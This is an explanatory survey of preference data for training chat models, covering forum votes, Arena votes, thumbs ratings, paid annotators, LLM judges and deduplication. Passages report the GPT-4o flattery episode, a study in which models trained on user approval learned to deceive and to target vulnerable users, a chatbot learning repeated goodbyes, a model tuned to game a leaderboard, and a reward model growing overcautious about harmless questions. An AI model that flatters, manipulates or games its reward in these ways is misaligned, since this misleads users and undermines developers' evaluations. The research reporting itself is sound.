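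Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice from the same model, once with prompts from the latest version's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more activity per active user. This is good evidence for training on current logs, even when the users' reactions aren't the reward.

V12, the only version that failed, had looked best by the team's measure. A reward model scored V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but activity per active user fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

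Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes, but decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the reward would have discouraged the model from asking. Users also gave a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, a habit that had distorted the Love reward too. The team used these predictions only to help choose among candidate replies for SFT.

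## Votes on web forums as preference labels

Readers of web forums vote on answers, and those votes can be used to rank two answers to the same question. This produces the preference pairs that most chat logs lack. The answers are off-policy, though, because people wrote them.

Most of this data comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Reddit consists of thousands of topic forums called subreddits, and Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers. An answer's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked can also accept one answer.

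Developers have to decide how much that acceptance is worth. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, count it as one more upvote. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 for the accepted answer and 0 for the others. Suppose the accepted answer has 7 upvotes and another has 15. By this formula both score 4, so they can't form a pair. By the WorldPM rule the scores are 8 and 15, and the answer that the asker passed over becomes the better one.

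### The advantage of posting early

Earlier answers have more time to collect votes. To correct for this, Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues included a pair of Reddit comments in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. The dataset contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits.

Suppose someone asks how to rescue an oversalted soup and gets three answers:

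| Comment | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: add a potato | 9:00 | 40 |
| B: dilute it with unsalted stock | 12:00 | 25 |
| C: double everything except the salt | 15:00 | 60 |

SHP would keep the preferences C over A and C over B, but drop A over B. A comment's score is $s = nq$, where $n$ is the number of people who read it and $q$ is the average vote per reader. If 1,000 people read A and 500 read B, then A has 0.04 votes per reader and B has 0.05. In that case, B's readers liked it more, and A has the higher score only because more people saw it. But if C had no more readers than A and still has a higher score, its $q$ must be higher.

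The argument fails if the later comment had more readers, which can happen when a few quick votes lift it to the top of the page. Stanford also warns of herding, where a high score attracts more upvotes because scores are public. The rule also means that the first comment in a thread can only be labeled the worse of a pair, however good it is.

A popular thread can produce hundreds of pairs, so Stanford suggests using at most five per post. It also suggests preferring pairs in which one score is at least double the other. In a test on the cooking subreddit, a model trained on this smaller set was more accurate on most pairs. On Stack Exchange, however, Wang and colleagues found that pairs differing by one or two votes trained a reward model about as well as pairs differing by 11 or more, although the model trained on the close pairs scored 5 points lower on one benchmark and 4 points higher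 on another. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange data and has millions of examples.

### Preference model pretraining

Anthropic tried forum votes on a large scale in 2021. Askell and colleagues trained a preference model (also called a reward model) first on public data and then on a small set of labels for their target task. They called the first stage preference model pretraining.

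| Source | Training pairs | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | answer with the higher score | answer with the lower score |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | section after an editor undid suspected vandalism | section before |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | comment with more upvotes | comment with fewer |

The Reddit pairs came from a list of subreddits that the researchers trusted, with no correction for posting time.

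Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on forum votes helped more with later tasks when the model didn't have to learn the forum's ranking. They split each pair of texts into two separate judgements, matching the better text with the label "good" and the worse text with "bad". This raised accuracy on later tasks by about 5 points with 500 task labels and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking before it can learn a different one. The model also had to keep predicting the text of the better answers. Without that, pretraining on votes eventually did more harm than good, perhaps because the model relied on trivial features such as length.

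The paper reports higher accuracy from the same number of labels, so it is hard to say how many human labels this saved. With 500 pairs, the gain was clear for models above about a billion parameters. It was smaller with 5,000 pairs and mostly limited to sets of under about 10,000. Only one of the seven later tasks used people's comparisons of texts, which were summaries. The others tested common sense and ethical judgement, so the experiment provides little evidence about chat.

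Votes may not have been essential. When Askell and colleagues replaced the lower-voted Reddit comment with text from a model, the pretraining helped more on the common-sense task and slightly more on summaries, possibly because both tasks contain model-written text. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for images and text by pairing web captions with altered copies. They needed human labels only to choose which layer of an existing model to read, and the largest version of their reward model matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks.

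### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tested whether reward models keep improving with more votes, as language models do with more text. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two replies.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
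|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

Training on Stack Exchange gave better results than training on any other forum on every test, and the resulting model predicted people's votes between chatbots better than ArmoRM did. Training only on the mathematics questions worked about as well as training on the whole network. Wang and colleagues then collected every usable pair from Stack Exchange, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

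| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | improved with more data | improved | improved |
| Picking correct answers in maths, code, knowledge and instruction following | no improvement | improved on two tests, got worse on some harder ones | improved on all six |
| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

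The last row is surprising for a model trained on human preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute it to style. Early in training, the model picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% when it was the shorter one. More data mostly improved accuracy when the right answer was shorter, so the model relied less on length, while crowd voters and GPT-4 still favored long answers. When the researchers used WorldPM to choose among a chatbot's replies, the chatbot's AlpacaEval score peaked after WorldPM had trained on only 600,000 pairs. Its score on Arena-Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for concise answers, kept rising until 10 million.

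Style can't be the whole explanation, because training on more votes still didn't help after a statistical correction for length and formatting. With that correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests.

WorldPM is more useful as a starting point for further training. Wang and colleagues trained the largest WorldPM model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Starting from WorldPM raised accuracy at picking correct mathematics answers from 69.9% to 77.2%, and at predicting Chatbot Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%. With a set of 800,000 comparisons, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8 percentage points. Like Askell and colleagues, they found that forum votes help most when better labels are scarce. Results on safety tests were mixed, and with more training the model became more cautious about harmless questions that sound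 dangerous.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange, which suggests that Stack Exchange's votes were cleaner. A model trained only on the removed pairs picked the correct answer about 35% of the time, well below chance. They take such pairs as genuine human preferences that a filter would wrongly delete, but the experiment can't establish this because random votes could produce the same pattern. If every pair were labelled by coin toss and only those that contradicted the reward model were kept, a model trained on them would also learn the opposite of the reward model's preferences.

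### Transfer to chatbot replies

Earlier tests were less encouraging. SteamSHP-XL is a reward model with 3 billion parameters that Stanford trained on SHP and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that SteamSHP-XL picked the preferred comment 75.7% of the time on SHP, but picked the preferred chatbot reply only 52.8% of the time on Meta's own helpfulness test. Guessing would score about 50%, though the test was hard: GPT-4 reached 58.6% and Meta's reward model 63.2%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2%, so it usually preferred the more harmful reply, but Stanford says SHP isn't meant for reducing harm. Meta still included over a million Stack Exchange pairs and 75,000 SHP pairs in its reward data, and saw no negative effects from the public datasets.

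In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used forum pairs to train an assistant directly. They applied DPO to Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with 14 preference datasets. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains model-written replies scored separately for qualities such as helpfulness.

| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Instruction following | Average |
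|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Half a million forum pairs raised the average by at most one point, while one-eighth as many synthetic pairs raised it by 4 points. Both forum sets made the model more truthful but worse at coding, even though Stack Exchange contains a lot of code.

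The coding loss seems to come partly from DPO. Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model on 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs and used it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to score Tülu's own replies. The coding score was 46.4, compared with 42.4 for DPO on the same pairs. PPO had a similar advantage with most other datasets, so the gap isn't specific to forums, but it does fit the WorldPM results: forum votes are more useful for training a model to judge answers than for training one to write them.

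### What earns an upvote

Scores also reflect jokes, agreement and local custom. *The Language of Approval* (2025) tries to predict comment scores in 100 subreddits from features that exist before anyone votes, such as readability, toxicity and the share of questions. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, treats votes as partly a response to how people write and what each community rewards. These customs are hard for outsiders to learn, and language models in *VASTU* (2026) struggled to tell which comments a given subreddit would vote into its top 5%.

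Stanford researchers found that a model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly in an unrelated one, such as from cooking to cars. This seems to contradict the WorldPM result that training on mathematics questions is enough for other subjects. The results probably differ because Stack Exchange's sites share rules and moderation, while each subreddit has its own, although WorldPM's models were also larger and were tested on chatbot replies.

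In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) wanted to capture the social part of the voting signal. They trained a reward model on 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits, counting a comment as good if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They used this reward model to train six small models with PPO. On prompts from an ordinary chat dataset, all six got slightly better at recognizing humour, but none scored above 0.53, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. All six also did worse on TruthfulQA, while their general knowledge barely changed.

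Scott and Roberts conclude that Reddit's votes reward popularity over accuracy. Their abstract describes the loss of truthfulness as universal, but three of the six models improved on TruthfulQA when they were trained on Reddit conversations instead. The experiment also has no control with a reward model from another source, so PPO itself could account for some of the decline. Ivison and colleagues found that truthfulness improved with Stack Exchange and SHP-2. SHP's creators chose subreddits where people value helpful, fairly objective answers, whereas KARMA's data includes every kind of community, so whether truthfulness rises or falls may depend on the choice of forum.

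Better prediction of votes didn't produce a better assistant. When Scott and Roberts gave the reward model each comment's subreddit and posting time, its accuracy on Reddit rose by 3–4%. But Falcon-1B, one of the two models they trained with it, became more toxic and worse at humour than before training. A comment's subreddit and posting time help predict its score without any understanding of its content.

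For some tasks, popularity is closer to the goal. *LitBench* (2025) uses Reddit votes on stories to test judges of creative writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) takes about 6,000 pairs of human-written stories, after dropping those with very little engagement, but most of its 100,000 pairs come from other methods. *LLUMI* (2026) uses 4,390 pairs based on votes in mental-health communities to train a model to write supportive replies, then runs a second round of DPO using human evaluations.

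### Many strangers or one user

Forum voters usually judge answers to someone else's problem. If the question is what to pack for Norway, they can upvote a list that is wrong for the asker's trip in January. A chatbot user planning that trip would notice the mistake at once. The closest forum equivalent to that user is the asker, who can accept an answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that askers may accept an answer too early or never accept one, and that voters pay more attention to answers near the top or already accepted.

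Voters have the advantage of seeing several answers side by side. Adding up many votes also evens out individual tastes, but it can't remove a bias that voters share, and herding makes their judgments less independent. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes, so many preference pairs depend on a handful of people.

Reward models trained on users' reactions and on forum votes have performed similarly so far. WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions, correctly predicts 62.5% of Chatbot Arena votes. The 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs correctly predicts 62.8%. WildReward started from a newer base model, so the near tie doesn't prove that a user's reaction is more useful for training than a pair of forum scores.

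## Ratings from users, paid annotators and models

Forum voters compare answers that people wrote. To get ratings of a chatbot's replies instead, a developer can ask its users, pay annotators, or use another language model. All three can rate replies to prompts from a log or a web page, but they don't all have the same information.

| Rater | What the rater sees | What the developer records | Payment |
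|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user | one reply to their own request | thumbs up or down | none |
| Chatbot Arena visitor | two replies to their own request, from unnamed models | left, right, tie or both bad | free use of the models |
| HelpSteer3 annotator | someone else's conversation and two replies | a score from −3 to 3 and a written reason | wages |
| GPT-4, for UltraFeedback | a request and several replies | scores for qualities such as helpfulness | computing costs |

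Reported agreement between raters depends on the measure used. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, with ties either included or excluded. Other papers use kappa or accuracy against an answer key, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### Arena votes

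Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS started and Arena (formerly LMArena) now runs, asks users to compare models' answers instead of scoring them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that it would be hard to get so many people to follow one grading scale. Users type whatever they like and can keep chatting until they have a favourite. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

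These visitors agreed with experts on 72% to 83% of comparisons. Experts agreed with each other on 79% of comparisons in one set and 90% in another, so the crowd did only somewhat worse. Surge AI, however, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, often because voters had preferred an impressive-looking reply to a correct one. Surge sells human annotation, which competes with free votes, and it counted its own judgement as the right answer.

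Voters have also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that stayed the same throughout. They describe a voter who sees replies of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a threshold $r$ for what is acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

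Suppose the two replies are worth 5 and 6 to this voter. With a threshold of 4, the second reply wins. If the threshold later rises to 7, both replies are bad, although the second is still the better one.

The votes fit this description:

| Votes on unchanged pairs of models | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "both are bad", all voters | +1.71 |
| "both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
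| "both are bad", all voters, 2024 only | +1.91 |
| stronger model's share of decisive votes, 2024 only | 0.00 |

In 14 pairs of chatbots that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. The trend remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for language and seven measures of prompt difficulty, but their data has no prompt text, so they couldn't rule out subtler changes in the prompts as a cause.

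This drift is a problem for single marks, the kind of data KTO uses. If thumbs ratings drift in the same way, a reply that earned a thumbs-up in 2023 might have earned a thumbs-down a year later, and a developer who mixes the two years trains on two different standards. Choices between two replies remained stable. Chen and colleagues corrected the absolute votes by estimating each month's drift from other models' pairs and subtracting it, which cut a model's average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

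### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 was trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version then took about another day.

The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that users' ratings had probably made the flattery worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies, but it did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

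Like the reward, the release tests relied partly on user approval, so they were unlikely to catch a fault that approval had encouraged in training. OpenAI first gave the update to a small number of users, and measures such as their thumbs ratings suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and chose to trust the users. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the user tests looked good.

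*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) had warned about this kind of training five months earlier. Williams and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in averages across users.

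The simulation shows that a model can learn from approval to target particular people, but not how often real users would reward this. Later reports from live products describe milder failures that affected users more generally, such as ChatGPT's flattery and the repeated goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from "Love" reactions. A company that looks only at averages could still miss failures that affect only some users.

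### The dispute over Arena's data

Arena's votes come from the public, but the data doesn't reach all developers equally. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million comparisons and estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

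Part of the difference comes from how often Arena shows each model, and part from who hosts the model. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. When a third party hosted the model, the developer could often request only 20% of the conversations. Testing several unreleased versions at once also brings in more data. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. When Cohere tried this, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

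To test how useful the data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each of three mixtures of equal size. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
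| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general-knowledge performance fell slightly. The researchers used SFT, so the experiment shows the value of Arena's conversations, not its votes.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It objects that the experiment can't show a gain on Arena itself because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts.

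In its reply, LMArena also puts open models' share of the data at 40.9% and says its critics put it at 8.8%. The disagreement is smaller than these figures suggest, because Singh and colleagues count fully open models (8.9%) separately from models with only their weights released (29.7%), and the two add up to 38.6%. The two sides still disagree about whether the data is distributed fairly. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test several versions if capacity allows.

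Testing many versions also lets a company publish only its highest score, which is partly luck. LMArena estimates that this adds about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. But Willison, responding to an earlier statement from LMArena, argued that the practice gives companies a strong incentive to game the site. For example, LMArena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison). According to Surge AI, when asked the time, this version produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering.

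LMArena has since changed some of its rules. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. But these records contain only the vote and the models' names, not the conversation text, which is more useful for training. As of April 2026, Arena still let companies test several unreleased versions of their models and shared conversations with those companies, though it marked the scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June.

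### Paid annotators and HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets rely on paid annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the third, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by taking prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT and having 17 models write new replies. More than 6,400 people compared the replies. Annotators needed a relevant degree to rate science questions and experience as software engineers to rate code. They could search the web but not use language models. The dataset has 40,476 comparisons, each judged by at least three annotators, who explained their judgements in a sentence or two.

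The annotators' weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.89. This is very high, but NVIDIA calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where a negative score favours the first reply. NVIDIA keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 3, and records their rounded average, 2. This discards the scores of the two annotators who preferred the first reply, and the remaining three agree almost perfectly. NVIDIA also drops a comparison if its three closest scores are more than 2 points apart. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which is probably a better guide to how often people agree before such filtering.

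The choice of annotators may also affect the labels. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled most of the English data, usually rated one reply clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the other languages, gave more cautious scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train their staff differently, although the prompts also differed.

Annotators judge by the instructions they receive. For code, NVIDIA asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons chose the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, while one trained only on the science comparisons did so 66.7% of the time. JudgeBench scores only correctness, whereas the code labels also reflect comments and style, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad.

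Annotators, like forum voters, have to guess what the user wanted. NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies but kept the user's messages, so longer conversations have the same mismatch between the user's messages and the earlier replies as Jin and colleagues' training data.

Even so, the labels produced strong reward models. Llama-3.3-70B scored 73.7% on JudgeBench after training on the English comparisons, compared with 68.6% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 64.9% when trained on an earlier Skywork mixture of human and model labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, so the raters may not explain the whole gap. The raters' expertise also didn't remove the reward model's preference for length. The English reward model preferred a short correct reply to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong reply was longer.

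### UltraFeedback and LLM judges

UltraFeedback, from October 2023, replaced annotators with GPT-4. It was the best of the 14 preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested with DPO, so a model's labels can be useful. They are also quick to collect, but producing them takes computation. An LLM judge may write hundreds of tokens before giving a verdict, while a reward model needs about as much computation as generating a single token. Wang and colleagues put the difference in computation at more than a hundredfold for models of similar size.

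GPT-4's accuracy on RewardBench is 86.0%. This figure may be too high, because GPT-4 helped decide the right answers to some of the benchmark's harder chat questions. Agreement with users is lower. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on PPE, a test built from Arena votes, GPT-4o matched people's choices 67.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%.

Some of the remaining errors are systematic. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. If a developer uses it to label pairs in which one reply comes from such a model, the new assistant will learn some of GPT-4's habits as if users preferred them.

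An LLM judge with biases similar to the reward model's may then rate the trained assistant highly. NVIDIA used its reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B further. The English reward model, whose scores are easily influenced by response length, raised the assistant's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual one, which is much less sensitive to length, raised it only to 69.8. The English model may be better at judging responses to English prompts, but because an LLM judge gave the Arena-Hard scores, they can't show whether the larger gain came from that or from a shared bias toward length.

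### People and models labelling the same data

The Skywork paper makes the most direct comparison of human and automated labels. Liu and colleagues began with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset. They then had either people or LLM judges decide which pairs to keep from a sample of public preference pairs. Filtering by people raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by LLM judges alone raised it by 0.1, which could easily be chance.

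They also tested how much help the annotators needed:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| no new data | 71.0 | |
| the conversation and two replies | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| also notes on the task and what a good reply needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| also search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

People working unaided did little better than the LLM judges. The same annotators labelled a different sample of pairs in each test, and the choice of sample could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may come from sampling alone. The 3.2-point gain is much more convincing. But a language model wrote the notes, and annotators could use other models to check facts or run code, so these labels aren't purely human. The experiment supports having people use models and remain responsible for the decision, rather than having people or models work alone.

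Such labels are too expensive for millions of pairs, so Liu and colleagues used them to guide LLM judges. They tested the reward model on pairs that people had labelled and looked for similar unlabelled pairs wherever it was wrong or unsure. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, the number of similar pairs is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

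where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. A wrong prediction brings in eight new pairs, a correct one with $p = 0.6$ brings in four, and one with $p = 0.9$ only one. LLM judges then label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompt. The hard cases therefore go to models, but the models have human decisions to follow. This added 0.9 points over plain LLM labelling, less than human filtering but at far lower cost.

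The full process reduced 40 million public pairs to 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the public labels were backwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

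Better tools can correct an annotator's factual errors, but they can't supply details only the user knows, such as the date of a trip to Norway. The user has those details but may rate a reply highly for being pleasant before finding out whether it is useful. Like the annotator, an LLM judge lacks those details, and it also favors replies similar to its own.

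## Duplicates, test leakage and planted examples

People and LLM judges rate one example at a time, so they can miss faults that are visible only across a whole dataset, such as a prompt repeated 200,000 times.

### Repeated prompts and copied pages

Some people use free chatbots to process data in bulk. In the non-toxic version of WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, which are 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Conversations that use these templates make up 39% of the dataset. Besides the Blockman Go bot and the Midjourney prompt, the ten most common templates include requests to decide whether a text is a job description, tidy up lists of ingredients and translate recipes into French. Another 44,020 conversations ask for synthetic data, apparently because someone was using the chatbot to build another dataset. Nearly all of the top ten arrived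 in bursts after September 2024, probably from automated scripts.

On the web, duplicates appear when sites republish the same article or product description. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) quotes earlier duplication rates of 6.7% for C4, a cleaned web crawl, and 18.6% for RealNews, a collection of news pages.

A template that makes up 6% of a log accounts for roughly 6% of the training, even if the model learns little from the later copies. Duplicates can also make test results unreliable if one copy ends up in the training set and another in the test set.

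### Finding near-copies with MinHash

Exact matching misses most template prompts. Of 13,197 WildChat prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication* identified 5.81% as duplicates with exact matching and 31.32% with MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap.

Take the prompts "What should I pack for Norway?" and "What should I pack for Spain?". MinHash works as follows:

1. Split each prompt into overlapping three-word phrases. Each prompt has four, and three of them are the same in both.
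2. Number all the phrases in a random order, and record the lowest number in each prompt.
3. Repeat this with other random orders.
4. Count how often the two prompts have the same lowest number.

| Phrase | Found in | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what should I | both | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| should I pack | both | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| I pack for | both | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| pack for Norway | Norway prompt | 5 | 1 | 2 |
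| pack for Spain | Spain prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Lowest, Norway prompt** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Lowest, Spain prompt** | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lowest numbers match in two of the three orders, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The true value, called the Jaccard similarity, is 0.6, because the prompts share three of their five distinct phrases. The estimate works because the lowest numbers match exactly when both prompts contain the phrase numbered 1, which has a 3 in 5 chance of happening. More orders give a better estimate. Jiang and colleagues used 128 orders for WebR and treated instructions with a similarity above 0.7 as duplicates, so they would have kept both of these prompts. Changing one word near the middle of a 200-word template changes only three phrases, so the two versions have a similarity of 0.97.

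Each text is now a short list of numbers, but a million texts still form about 500 billion pairs. Developers therefore cut the lists into bands and compare two texts only if all the numbers in at least one band match. With $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, the chance of comparing two texts with similarity $s$ is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With 16 bands of 8 hash values, the probability that the program compares two documents is over 99.9% if their similarity is 0.9 and about 6% if it is 0.5, so the program skips most unrelated pairs.

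Deduplication can remove most of a log. An n-gram, in the last row below, is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens.

| Log | Source | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) | MinHash | 990,000 | 520,000 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) | repeated and template prompts | 777,000 | 295,000 |
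| WildChat-4.8M, English, without the first release | *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) | frequent 7-grams | 1,016,665 | 247,830 |

The last cut is the largest, which fits Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that most of the automated traffic came late. Some repeated prompts are genuine, though, since many people may copy the same popular prompt from a website. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a less strict rule for WildChat, keeping up to five prompts that share their first 100 characters.

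Jiang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on WebR data with and without MinHash deduplication. Without it, the model's average fell from 28.4 to 27.6 on three instruction-following scores and from 52.4 to 51.9 on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These losses are small, but the WebR data probably had far fewer repeats to remove than a chat log, because a model wrote its instructions from varied web pages.

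### Test questions in the training data

People paste benchmark questions into chatbots to test them, and websites publish the same questions with their answers. A model trained on this text can score well on the benchmark from memory.

The usual check for test leakage looks for n-grams that appear in both test questions and training prompts. *Tulu 3* counts a token of a test question as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also appears in a training prompt, and treats the question and prompt as overlapping if that prompt matches more than half of the question's tokens. Suppose a test question has 20 tokens. If a user pasted the first 12 into a prompt, 60% would match and the check would catch it. If the user pasted the whole question but changed the eighth and sixteenth tokens, 18 tokens would be the same, but the check would find nothing because no eight consecutive tokens would match.

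The Tulu 3 team applied this to public datasets. The table shows how much of each test overlaps with the training data.

| Training data | Test | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HumanEval, coding problems | 17.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MMLU | 10.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GSM8K | 8.9% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | Do-Anything-Now, jailbreak prompts | 54.0% |
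| OpenAssistant 2, English | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca, synthetic coding tasks | HumanEval | 70.7% |

Logs clearly have a leakage problem, but the worst case for coding is a synthetic dataset. Some of the overlap with AlpacaEval may exist because that benchmark took its questions from existing alignment datasets, and those questions have no fixed answers to memorize. Still, Ichinose and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 to compare LMSYS prompts with web-based data, and familiar questions could have helped the models trained on LMSYS prompts.

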